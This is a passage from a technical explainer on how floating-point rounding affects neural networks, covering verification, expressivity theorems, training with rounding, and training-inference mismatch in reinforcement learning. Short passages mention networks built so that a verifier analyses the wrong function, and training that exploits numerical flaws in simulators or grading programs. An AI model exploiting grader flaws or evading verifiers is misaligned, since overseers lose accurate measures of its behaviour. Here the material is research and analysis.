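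The bit-level model is also slow. In one experiment with a neural controller, a training stage that took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch took about 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long.

TorchLean's robustness results are correspondingly modest. On 30 MNIST problems in the style of VNN-COMP, its plain intervals proved none and its linear bounds proved six. An external program found bounds strong enough for 13, but TorchLean accepts such bounds only after its own checker has replayed them. For speed, the checker in this experiment used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic instead of IEEE32Exec, so the results still depend on arithmetic that Lean has not verified.

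### Which methods work for larger networks?

Changing the arithmetic is the only one of these approaches that scales easily. A designer can rule out integer overflow one layer at a time, even in a very large network. If the remaining steps are also exact or follow fixed rounding rules, every machine will produce the same output. As with batch-invariant kernels, getting the same output everywhere does not prove that it is correct or robust.

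Proofs about the rounded network are still limited to much smaller systems. Software verifiers handle at most a few hundred neurons, and the experiments with CoMPAQt and TorchLean's verifier cover only small image classifiers and controllers. For a float32 classifier with several layers of hundreds of neurons, a worst-case error bound like Murray's is currently more practical than verifying the arithmetic bit by bit.

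## Can a network compute with rounding alone?

A network made only of multiplications and additions can compute very little in exact arithmetic. In floating point, rounding lets such a network compute almost any function in principle. Proving that a suitable network exists, writing down its weights, and finding them by automatic search are three different tasks.

### Linear layers in exact arithmetic

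As the attack on CROWN showed, two layers with no activation function between them are equivalent to one layer when nothing rounds. The same holds for any number of layers, so without rounding, a deep linear network can compute only what a single layer can.

XOR is a simple function that a linear network cannot compute. It takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A single layer computes mx + ny + c for some constants m, n and c. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so c is 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so m and n are both 1. But then (1, 1) gives 2, and XOR requires 0. Designers put activation functions such as ReLU between the layers to overcome this limit.

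### Nonlinear functions from rounding and underflow

Adding a large constant and subtracting it again produces a step function. Between 2^23 and 2^24, float32 numbers are 1 apart, so 2.3 + 2^23 rounds to 2^23 + 2, and subtracting 2^23 leaves 2. Every input from 1.5 to 2.5 gives 2, and slightly larger inputs give 3. For negative inputs the steps are half as wide, because float32 numbers just below 2^23 are 0.5 apart, so −2.3 becomes −2.5.

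Underflow offers another way. Suppose a machine flushes subnormal numbers to zero, and a program multiplies x by 2^-126, the smallest normal float32 number, and then by 2^126. If x is smaller than 1 in magnitude, the first product is subnormal, so the machine flushes it and the program returns 0. Otherwise, both multiplications change only the exponent, and the program returns x exactly. For inputs above −1, the result resembles a ReLU that stays at 0 until x reaches 1, then jumps to 1.

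The underflow method depends on flush-to-zero. A machine that keeps subnormal numbers would only round a small x to a multiple of 2^-23, which changes it by at most 0.00000006.

At this scale, even a short sum can depend heavily on the order of addition. With m = 2^-126, the sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is exactly 1.9m. If a flushing machine adds the first two numbers first, it gets 0.9m, flushes it to 0 and ends with m. If it adds the last two first, it gets −0.6m, flushes it to 0 and ends with 2.5m.

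### Building a network by hand

The step function is enough to build a linear network that computes XOR in float32:

- The first layer computes g = x + y and h = 0.4x + 0.4y + 2^23.
- The second layer passes g on and computes k = h − 2^23.
- The output layer computes g − 2k.

| Inputs | 0.4x + 0.4y | k after rounding | Output in float32 | Output in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
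| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The exact network computes 0.2(x + y), and a verifier that merged the layers would analyse that function instead of XOR.

The construction also depends on the order of addition. If the software starts with the bias of 2^23 when it computes h, each 0.4 is rounded away separately, so k is always 0 and the output for (1, 1) is 2. A compiler allowed to simplify expressions could cancel the two constants, which would turn the network back into 0.2(x + y).

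Subtracting one neuron from another is essential here. If a single number passes through a chain of additions and multiplications by positive constants, rounding can make two different inputs equal but can never reverse their order. The computer scientist Tom Murphy VII gives a striking example of what subtraction adds in *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023), a paper from *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*, the proceedings of a humorous conference. The expression

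(x − 4096) − x + 4096

is always 0 in exact arithmetic. In float16, take x = −1.5. The first subtraction gives −4097.5, which rounds to −4096 because float16 numbers are 4 apart in that range. Subtracting x gives −4094.5, which rounds to −4094, and adding 4096 gives 2. For x = −1 and x = −3 the result is 0, so the function rises and falls again.

Murphy used such tricks to build a processor. It computes the logical AND of two bits by adding them, multiplying the sum by about 0.4985 and rounding to a whole number, almost as in the XOR network. It builds the other logical operations from AND and uses similar functions for arithmetic on bytes. The processor replaces the one in an emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console. With only additions and multiplications, it can't run just the instruction it needs, so it runs all 256 possible instructions at every step and keeps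 the right result. Ordinary code still handles memory and the main loop. The emulator completed the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* at 8.6 seconds per frame, so 36 seconds of play took over five hours.

### What the theorems prove

Mathematicians have long known that networks with suitable activation functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The classical proofs assume exact arithmetic, and some of their constructions fail in floating point. For example, in exact arithmetic the difference of two ReLUs can tell whether a floating-point number x is at least 1:

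ReLU(2^24 x − (2^24 − 1)) − ReLU(2^24 x − 2^24)

This formula gives 0 for float32 numbers below 1 and gives 1 for all others. When a machine rounds every step to float32, the formula still works for x below 2, but from 2 to 2^24 the result is always 0 because rounding removes the difference between the two large terms.

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, repaired the construction by first moving every input close to the threshold, where the formula works. They consider two activations, ReLU and a step function that returns 1 for inputs of at least 0 and otherwise 0. Their assumptions about the arithmetic are:

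- The format has at least five exponent bits and a significand that is not too long for its exponent range. Float16, bfloat16, float32 and float64 all qualify.
- The machine rounds to nearest, keeps subnormal numbers and adds from left to right.
- The number of inputs d is at most 2^23 in float32, 1,024 in float16 and 128 in bfloat16. An MNIST image, with 784 pixels, is therefore too large for the bfloat16 version of the theorem.

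Under these conditions, a ReLU network with four layers and 20dn + 5n parameters can reproduce any n examples exactly, as long as no two have the same input. The inputs must also stay below a size limit, which is about 16 in float16. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the formula gives about 940 million parameters. Step networks need three layers and 6dn + 2n parameters.

Park and colleagues also prove that both kinds of network can approximate any continuous function on inputs between 0 and 1. The error can be as small as the error from rounding the correct answer to the format. But these theorems require a nonlinear activation, so they don't apply to purely linear networks.

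Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, do cover linear networks. Take any function f of d real numbers, continuous or not, and let F(x) be f(x) rounded to the format. The theorem states that some network N satisfies

N(x) = F(x) for every x in the format whose entries lie between −1 and 1

It also states that, for every box B of such inputs, plain interval analysis of N gives an interval that runs exactly from the smallest value of F on B to the largest.

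The format again needs at least five exponent bits, which all four formats above have. The proof assumes rounding to nearest, subnormal numbers and left-to-right addition. The intervals use the network's own rounding instead of rounding outward, so they describe the deployed network and not the same network in exact arithmetic.

The activation function has to meet three conditions. In simplified form, they are:

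- It can return exactly 0 and also some value of moderate size, and stays between these two outputs for all inputs in between.
- It has a threshold that separates its outputs, with everything to the left of the threshold giving lower values than everything to the right, or the reverse.
- It does not rise or fall too steeply away from the threshold.

Hwang and colleagues show that ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and several other common activations meet the conditions if the software rounds their results correctly. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, also meets them. A network that uses it as its activation has only linear layers, so linear networks can compute every function on this range of inputs in floating point.

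The proof builds the network in stages. Rounding first maps all inputs below some number z to one value and all others to another, much as the step function turns everything from 1.5 to 2.5 into 2. This gives a test for whether an input is at least z. The network combines such tests to check whether an input lies in a given box, and combines boxes to cover any set of inputs. Finally, for each possible output value, the network tests whether F(x) is at least that large, and adds up the corresponding increments. Rounding also helps in these long sums, because a large enough total stops changing when the network adds another small term.

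The same method shows that any program that always finishes and turns finite floating-point numbers into finite or infinite ones has an equivalent that uses only additions, multiplications and constants, with no loops or branches. The result covers all finite inputs, not just those from −1 to 1.

The proof gives a method for choosing the weights, and Hwang and colleagues have published a Python program that carries it out. However, the networks this general method produces are far too large for practical problems. Float32 has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, so there are about 2.1 billion to the power of 784 possible inputs with 784 pixels, and an arbitrary function can have a different value for each. Particular functions, such as XOR, can have much smaller networks.

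They also prove that for any robust classifier, there is a network that makes the same predictions and that interval analysis can prove robust. They cite accuracies on CIFAR-10 of over 99 per cent for ordinary networks but less than 63 per cent for the best provably robust ones. The theorem implies that this gap doesn't come from a limit on what provably robust networks can represent, but it doesn't give a practical way to train a better one.

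A later paper, *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026), extends the theory to any order of addition and to activation functions computed with small errors. It also identifies broad classes of activations for which the result fails, adding to earlier isolated examples such as the correctly rounded cosine. A network with weights chosen for one order of addition may still compute a different function in another order, as the XOR network does.

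### OpenAI's linear network for MNIST

A search procedure has found useful weights for a linear network at least once. In OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), Jakob Foerster trained a network with three linear layers and no activation functions to recognise handwritten digits. Each of the two hidden layers had 512 neurons.

The nonlinearity came from underflow. The program divided the first layer's results by 2^125 and multiplied the final scores by 2^125, so the numbers in between were around 2^-125, twice the smallest normal float32 number. The GPU library for matrix products kept subnormal numbers, but TensorFlow's own operations, including the one that adds the biases, flushed them to zero. Any hidden value that would have been below 0.5 in magnitude without the scaling therefore became 0. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the first layer's initial weights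 typically produce values of about 0.5, so the threshold affected many neurons from the start.

Backpropagation, the usual method of computing how a change in each weight would affect the result, can't detect this effect because it multiplies together the slopes that the operations would have in exact arithmetic. For the XOR network above, it gives a slope of 0.2 for each input everywhere. That slope implies that changing the input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) will raise the output by 0.2, but the float32 output falls from 1 to 0.

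The mismatch can be just as large in networks with ordinary activations. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that a floating-point network can produce almost any outputs while automatic differentiation computes almost any slopes for it.

Foerster instead used evolution strategies. This method makes many copies of the network with small random changes to the weights, runs them and moves the weights towards the changes that gave better results. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) compares it to simple hill-climbing and notes that it needs no backpropagation. The method uses only the results that the machine actually computes, so it automatically includes the effects of underflow. Averaging over many random changes also helps with sudden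 steps. A step function is flat almost everywhere, but some of the changed copies land on the other side of a step and show whether crossing it would help.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with values near underflow | over 99% | 96.7% |

The experiment changed both the training method and the scale of the numbers, so the table does not separate their effects. But a better training method alone could at most have found the best linear classifier, and backpropagation is unlikely to have fallen five percentage points short of that classifier's accuracy on the training images. OpenAI's explanation, that the search used underflow, is the most plausible.

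A more direct test would have been to run the trained weights on a machine that keeps subnormal numbers, but the post does not report such a test. On that machine the weights would compute an almost perfectly linear function, so accuracy should fall to what a linear classifier can achieve, or lower.

### Training with rounding as the activation

Murphy made a direct comparison of this kind in float16, where rounding errors are large, and tested two activation functions made only from additions and multiplications by constants.

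The simpler one, plus64, adds 64 to its input and subtracts it again. Between −1 and 1 it has steps of 1/16 for positive inputs and 1/32 for negative ones, so there are 49 possible outputs. (Murphy gives the number as 25, which is correct for a constant of 128.)

The other function, grad1, multiplies its input by 1 − 1/2048 five hundred times. It then multiplies the result by about 1.323, so that with floating-point rounding an input of 1 gives an output of 1. In exact arithmetic, the whole function would multiply its input by 1.0365.

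Between 0.5 and 1, float16 numbers are 1/2048 apart. In exact arithmetic, multiplying such a number x by 1 − 1/2048 lowers it by x/2048, which is between half a gap and a whole gap. The result is then rounded to the nearest float16 number, which is exactly one gap below x. Starting from 1, five hundred multiplications give 1 − 500/2048, or about 0.756, whereas the exact result is 0.783. Below 0.5 the gaps are half as wide, so each multiplication lowers the number by half as much.

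An input of 0.75 stays above 0.5 throughout, but an input of 0.6 falls below 0.5 along the way, where the gaps between floating-point numbers are narrower. Inputs that cross 0.5 lose less in total, and the amount depends on when they cross. The graph of output against input therefore consists of nearly straight pieces whose slopes alternate between about 1.32 and 0.66. An input of 0.5 gives about 0.5 and an input of 1 gives 1, but 0.75 gives only 0.67.

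Since float16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, Murphy calculated grad1 for all of them in advance and stored the results in a table. A second table held the function's slopes, which Murphy measured and smoothed so that backpropagation could use them. The weights were in float32 during training, but the program rounded every result to float16 whenever it ran the network. An earlier attempt to do all the training in float16 had worked badly.

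Murphy trained networks with the same layout and initial weights but different activations on three tasks. Two were MNIST and CIFAR-10. The third was to evaluate chess positions, with accuracy measured by how often the network agreed with Stockfish, a strong chess program, about which side was winning. Murphy also merged all the layers of the linear networks into the single layer that would be equivalent in exact arithmetic. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

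| Activation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | 99.39 | 73.11 | 78.17 |
| tanh | 98.93 | 67.82 | 78.53 |
| Sigmoid | 98.20 | 56.83 | 72.05 |
| grad1 | 97.29 | 53.56 | 78.92 |
| plus64 | 82.66 | 43.60 | 75.41 |
| None | 81.96 | 41.07 | 75.98 |
| grad1, layers merged | 39.19 | 30.58 | 58.19 |
| plus64, layers merged | 82.01 | 32.76 | 75.78 |
| None, layers merged | 81.98 | 41.04 | 75.98 |

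(Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 instead of replacing them with 0.)

The clearest evidence comes from merging a network's layers. Merging the layers of the grad1 network for MNIST reduced its accuracy from 97.29 to 39.19 per cent, although the merged and original networks compute the same function in exact arithmetic. Merging the layers of the network without an activation hardly changed its accuracy, so merging is harmless when a network doesn't depend on rounding.

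On MNIST, grad1 reached 97.29 per cent, 15 points more than Murphy's network without an activation. That gap overstates how much rounding adds to a well-trained linear classifier. Murphy's network without an activation reached only 82 per cent, ten points less than OpenAI's linear network, so the training method was probably not very good. But grad1 also scored well above OpenAI's 92 per cent. On CIFAR-10, grad1 was almost 20 points behind leaky ReLU, while on chess it was slightly ahead of every other activation. Murphy gives only one result for each activation on each task, so the small differences on chess may be due to chance.

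Neither grad1 nor OpenAI's network shows that ordinary training would discover such effects. OpenAI used evolution strategies, which measured the effects directly, and Murphy trained grad1 by giving backpropagation a table of slopes that described them. The training of plus64 was closer to normal practice, because backpropagation used a slope of 1, as if there were no rounding. With this training, plus64 brought little benefit: it was 2.5 points better than no activation on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points better on MNIST, but slightly worse on chess.

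Even so, merging the layers of the plus64 network for CIFAR-10 lowered its accuracy by almost 11 points. The trained weights depended on the rounding, although the slopes used in training were calculated without it. Most of that drop probably doesn't reflect useful computation, since weights trained on rounded values may work badly with exact ones. The 2.5-point advantage over a network with no activation is a better estimate of what the rounding contributed.

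## Could training come to rely on rounding effects?

Nobody appears to have documented an ordinarily trained network that relies on rounding. A network relies on rounding if it does its task worse when the same weights run in more exact arithmetic. OpenAI's and Murphy's linear networks probably meet that definition, but their designers set them up to use rounding or underflow. In ordinary training, rounding has mostly caused trouble, by stopping networks from learning, pushing their weights in harmful directions and contributing to the collapse of language-model training. Whether ordinary training could also produce a network that relies on rounding depends largely on how the training method calculates which way to change the weights.

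### What backpropagation can detect

Each training step with backpropagation begins with a forward pass, which runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A backward pass then estimates how each weight affects the loss, and an optimiser moves each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss.

The forward pass uses rounded values, but the backward pass uses the slopes that the operations have in exact arithmetic. For w + 2^23 − 2^23, that slope is 1, although the float32 result is flat between sudden jumps. The true slope wouldn't be more useful, because it is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation therefore gives no direct information about where the jumps are or whether crossing one would reduce the loss.

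However, the loss includes the effects of rounding, so training can still fit weights to those effects. Suppose a float32 network with a single weight w computes (w + 2^23) − 2^23 and should output 1. The loss is the squared error, and w starts at 0.35. The output is 0, so backpropagation gives a slope of 2 × (0 − 1) = −2. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step raises w by 0.1. After two steps w is 0.55, the output jumps to 1, the loss becomes zero and training stops. In exact arithmetic the output would be 0.55 and the loss about 0.2. The trained weight therefore gives the correct output only with rounding, even though backpropagation did not account for the jump.

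This works because the exact slope happens to point the right way, whereas in the float32 XOR network it points the wrong way. Backpropagation can therefore settle on weights that suit the rounding already present, but it doesn't guide training towards a new computation built from rounding. Murphy's plus64 networks fit this pattern, since the CIFAR-10 weights depended on the rounding but the rounding had added little to the accuracy.

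Rounding also makes the computed slopes inexact, which may make solutions that need very precise parameters harder to find. Karner, Kazeev and Petersen (2023), in *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation*, studied the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network's exact function. Many theoretical constructions need a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the number of layers, which requires very precise biases. Karner and colleagues modelled rounding as random noise in each update and proved, under some assumptions about the sizes of the slopes, that the expected number of pieces after an update grows only linearly with the number of layers. In their experiments, training reduced the number of pieces in networks that started with many, and did so faster at lower precision, though the effect was weaker than the theorem might suggest. The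 result doesn't cover steps that come from rounding itself, but it is a reason to doubt that gradient descent finds the kind of network used in those constructions.

### Methods that use only the outcome

Evolution strategies, which OpenAI used to train its linear network, can detect rounding effects that backpropagation misses, because they score altered copies of the network on the results the machine actually computes.

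*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained with this method entirely in integer arithmetic. The model has eight-bit weights and no activation functions. Its only nonlinearity is clipping, which replaces any result outside the eight-bit range with the nearest limit. With about a million altered copies per step, the model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, compared with 3.58 for a float32 transformer of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation and plain gradient descent. The evolutionary run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Because the researchers chose clipping in advance, the experiment shows that evolution can train a network to compute with the limits of a number format, but not that it would discover such a mechanism when ordinary activations are available.

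A search that can benefit from rounding may still fail to do so. Evolution strategies average scores over random changes of a typical size, so the effects of rounding steps much narrower than those changes tend to average out. Coarse formats have wider steps, and researchers already apply these methods to them. Sarkar and colleagues converted a seven-billion-parameter language model to eight-bit integers, after which it could not solve any of the school mathematics problems in their test. Evolutionary fine-tuning restored part of its ability. *Evolutionary fine tuning of quantized convolution-based deep learning models* (2026) mutates the stored low-precision weights directly, and *TerMeZO* (2026) lists several projects that fine-tune quantized language models without backpropagation. The computation required is also falling. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), recent work fine-tuned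 language models with only 30 altered copies per step, although researchers had long assumed that thousands were necessary.

Choosing among finished models is also an outcome-only method. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best test score may favour one whose weights happen to suit the test machine's rounding. This selection is weak, because picking one model out of 100 provides at most log2(100), or about 6.6, bits of information. It could favour a model that suits the rounding by chance, but it could not build up an elaborate mechanism.

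### Numerical flaws in simulators

Evolution has repeatedly exploited numerical errors in the programs that score its candidates. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field, three of which involve such errors:

- Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures. The simulator calculated movement in short time steps, and its errors accumulated when a creature moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts, which gave them free energy and unrealistic speed.
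- Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells. During the long steps their lowest cells sank into the ground, and the simulator's correction pushed them upwards and along.
- Robert Feldt evolved a controller for braking aircraft on a carrier deck. Some controllers produced a force too large for the program to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The program then calculated that the aircraft was under no stress and gave a perfect score.

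These cases show that a search by outcome can find numerical errors when they are large, repeatable and rewarded. They apply only partly to rounding in neural networks. The first two errors came from coarse time steps and were far larger than typical rounding errors. The third came from the limits of a number format, but probably not from ordinary floating-point arithmetic, despite the anecdote's title, since rolling over is typical of integers and IEEE floating-point numbers overflow to infinity instead. In all three cases the flaw was in the simulated world, not in the candidate's own arithmetic. Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such exploits happen.

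### Where reinforcement learning falls

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. This resembles evolution because the reward depends only on the outcome. But the weights still change by backpropagation, as the standard formula shows:

slope of the expected reward = average of R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

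Here R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y, and ∇ log π is the slope of that probability's logarithm with respect to the weights.

The formula does not use the slope of R. Reinforcement learning can therefore exploit a numerical flaw in a simulator or grading program, much as evolution can, by making the answers that trigger it more likely. The slope of log π, however, comes from backpropagation through the network. If rounding inside the network happens to produce a good answer, the update makes that answer more likely according to the exact slopes, but it contains no information about which change to the weights would strengthen the rounding effect. For rounding inside the network, reinforcement learning therefore has the same limitation as other training by backpropagation.

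### Rounding that stops learning

Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, start to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, examined why grokking often does not happen without weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. One of their tasks was addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible questions. They trained small ReLU networks and one-layer transformers on a fraction of the questions, often 40 per cent, and tested them on the rest.

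They traced the failure to rounding in the loss. If m is the highest score and z_y is the score of the correct class, the software computes

loss = m − z_y + log(e^(z_1 − m) + … + e^(z_n − m))

Suppose the correct class has a score of 17 and the only other class has a score of 0. The sum is 1 + e^-17, or about 1 + 4.1 × 10^-8. Float32 rounds this to 1, so the computed loss and the slope for the correct class are both exactly zero, and the example stops contributing to that part of the training. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes it from a second kind of collapse caused by underflow.

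Once a network has memorised its training examples, it can keep lowering the exact loss by multiplying all its scores by a constant. The predictions stay the same, but the scores grow until softmax collapse begins. In the experiments, improvement on new questions stopped at that point, which came earlier in float32 than in float64 and earlier still in float16. Artificially setting the same slopes to zero stopped learning in much the same way. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, the networks learned to answer new questions without weight decay.

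*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) found the same limits in a small transformer. Training stalled at a lead of about 5.5 in bfloat16 and repeatedly became unstable at about 16.6 in float32. These values are the natural logarithms of 2^8 and 2^24, where adding the next term to the 1 in the sum no longer changes the result. With a corrected loss, training passed both limits and reached 100 per cent accuracy on new questions in bfloat16, float32 and float64.

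Softmax collapse is a response to rounding, but the network does not rely on it. The scores grow because growth lowers the loss as computed in exact arithmetic, and the network would predict the same classes without rounding.

### Rounding that pushes the weights

Rounding can also add a false signal to training. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) explains a fault that users had been reporting for over two years. GPT-2, an early language model, would train normally in bfloat16 for several thousand steps, and then its loss would explode. The fault occurred when training used flash attention, a memory-saving way of computing attention.

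To find the cause, the researchers replayed the training data in the same order and changed one part of the calculation at a time. Using flash attention only in the second of twelve layers was enough to cause the failure. Attention in each layer has twelve parallel parts, called heads. Computing the output of six of these heads in float32 prevented the failure.

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors from different tokens. The software first scales the attention weights so that the largest is exactly 1. Sometimes several weights equalled 1, and the numbers they multiplied were mostly negative. Adding two such bfloat16 numbers can give a result that needs one more bit than the format can hold. If that extra bit is 1, the result would be exactly halfway between two bfloat16 values, but the much smaller terms in the sum are enough to make it round away from zero. In one example,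 −4.70399 was rounded to −4.71875. The outputs were therefore too negative on average.

The backward pass reuses these outputs, so the error carried over into the gradients. It pointed in a similar direction for different tokens and training steps, and accumulated in the model's weights until the loss exploded. Qiu and Yao then changed the scaling to keep tied attention weights below 1, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. With this change, the original model trained for 600,000 steps and a larger one for 100,000 without failing.

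Here, rounding errors moved the weights steadily in a direction that exact arithmetic would not have produced, instead of averaging out over a long training run as one might expect. The effect was harmful because nothing linked the direction of the error to a lower loss. A network could come to rely on rounding only if such a link existed.

### When training and inference round differently

Reinforcement learning of language models usually involves two programs. An inference engine generates the answers, and a training engine recomputes their probabilities and updates the weights. Both load the same weights but round differently, so they compute different probabilities for the same answer. This violates the policy-gradient formula's assumption that the answers are sampled from the same distribution whose gradients the training engine computes.

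Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, proposed a return to float16, which most developers had abandoned for bfloat16. They selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model solved in between 20 and 80 per cent of attempts. A reliable training method should raise accuracy on these to nearly 100 per cent. With bfloat16 for both training and inference, a standard algorithm peaked at 73 per cent in one software framework and 84 per cent in another, then collapsed. With float16 for both, accuracy reached about 99 per cent. Float16 is eight times as precise as bfloat16, and it reduced the mismatch over whole answers by a factor of about 24. Keeping bfloat16 for training but using float32 for inference also prevented collapse, though inference took nearly three times as long.

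Later experiments suggest that agreement between the engines matters more than precision. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) compared two ways of running the same operations. Compiled code combines several operations and keeps the intermediate results in float32, while uncompiled code rounds each result to bfloat16. Training was stable when both engines used compiled code or neither did, but it collapsed when only one did. In four models, matching the rounding in one place, the calculation that encodes each token's position, prevented collapse even though other small numerical differences remained.

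The same pattern appears with eight-bit numbers. In *FP8-RL* (2026), a model that generated answers in FP8 but trained in bfloat16 diverged after about 700 steps, while using FP8 for both kept the mismatch within a reasonable range. *Jet-RL* (2026) reports that mixing the two formats worked about as well as using only bfloat16 for answers of up to 4,000 tokens, but training quickly diverged at 8,000.

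The FP8-RL model and one of the models in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) are both mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a tiny difference can change which subnetworks a token goes to. In the *Diagnosing* experiment, the average training reward with an ordinary inference engine fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With an engine that matched the training engine exactly, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753.

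There is also evidence against a purely numerical explanation. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), float16 runs collapsed much like bfloat16 runs, and lowering the learning rate at the right time stabilised both. *Relax* (2026) found that float16 reduced the mismatch by a factor of 7.7 and sped up early learning, but the final rewards were nearly equal.

In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) found that bfloat16 training in their set-up collapsed only when the inference engine's compiler optimisations were on. With these off and the training and inference engines in exact agreement, bfloat16 still learned more slowly than float16.

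The remaining difference came from rounding the weights. Training keeps a float32 copy of every weight and rounds it to 16 bits before each use. A typical weight in their model was 0.025 and moved by about 0.000001 per step. At that rate, the rounded value changes only after about 60 steps in the same direction in bfloat16, and about 8 in float16. After four steps, 1.16 per cent of the rounded weights had changed in bfloat16 and 9.21 per cent in float16. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, removed the difference in learning speed. Float16 cannot always replace bfloat16, because it frequently overflowed when the researchers trained a model with 397 billion parameters.

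#### Do the weights adapt to one engine?

Qi and colleagues argue that weights trained in one engine are not the best ones for the other, and call the resulting loss the deployment gap. This would be a mild form of reliance on particular arithmetic. Their evidence is that the only bfloat16 method in their comparison that never collapsed peaked at 95 per cent on the training problems and 34 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 99 and 39 per cent for float16. But that method also learned slowly from noisy estimates, which could explain its lower scores even if the weights had not adapted to the training engine.

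Qi and colleagues also observed that the disagreement between the engines grew before a run collapsed, until one engine gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave them a probability near 0, with identical weights. Ke and colleagues also measured growing disagreement at fixed weights in runs that collapsed. Ordinary training had apparently made these networks so sensitive to rounding that small differences could decide their output. However, the networks were not using rounding to do the task better, because their accuracy was falling. Qi and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimisation but have not confirmed it. The disagreement does not always grow. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the purely numerical part of the mismatch stayed roughly constant during training.

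### Deliberate adaptation to rounding

Engineers sometimes want a network to adapt to rounding. In quantization-aware training, the forward pass rounds weights and activations to the low-precision format that the finished network will use. The backward pass usually treats rounding as having a slope of 1, as in the example with a single weight. The weights then settle at values that work well after rounding.

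Other methods adapt the rounding after training. *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) describes several, including AdaRound, which uses sample data to learn whether to round each weight up or down. Suppose a neuron has two weights of 0.4, both inputs are 1, and the format allows only whole numbers. Rounding to nearest turns both weights into 0, so the output falls from 0.8 to 0. Rounding one of them up instead gives 1, which is much closer to 0.8. A related method, SQuant, flips rounding decisions until the errors in each small filter add up to no more than half a rounding step.

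AdaRound and SQuant are designed to make rounding harmless, so the rounded network should resemble the original. Quantization-aware training can produce weights that work well only with rounding. In both cases the rounding is a known part of the design, so a verifier can include it in its model of the network.

### A network that relies on its solver's errors

The closest documented case of unintended reliance involves a different kind of numerical error, found in neural ODEs. A neural ODE is a network that defines how fast a vector z changes, dz/dt = f(z), instead of applying a fixed series of layers. A program called a solver applies this rule in small time steps to get from the input to the output. Larger steps take the result further from the exact solution.

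Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (*When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, 2020) trained neural ODEs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two artificial tasks, then ran the same weights with other solvers and step sizes. If the solver had taken large steps during training, switching to a more accurate solver sharply reduced the networks' accuracy. Below a critical step size, which differed between tasks, the networks worked equally well with any solver at least as accurate as the original.

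For example, suppose a network should learn to double z in one unit of time by solving dz/dt = kz. The exact solution requires k = ln 2, or about 0.69. A solver that takes a single step with Euler's method, the simplest one, computes z + kz, so training sets k to 1. With that k, two half-steps multiply z by 2.25, and the exact solution multiplies it by 2.72. *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) proves more generally that training finds approximately the equation for which the chosen solver gives the right answers, rather than the true equation.

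These networks relied on numerical error after ordinary training by backpropagation. But the solver's error changes smoothly with the weights, and these experiments backpropagated through the solver's actual steps, so the slopes included the error. Rounding provides no such slope. The neural ODE results therefore make reliance on rounding more plausible only by showing that training readily adapts to a numerical error that is large, repeatable and included in the slopes.

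### Arguments for and against reliance

No experiment has directly tested ordinarily trained networks for useful reliance on rounding, so the arguments on both sides are reasoning from related evidence.

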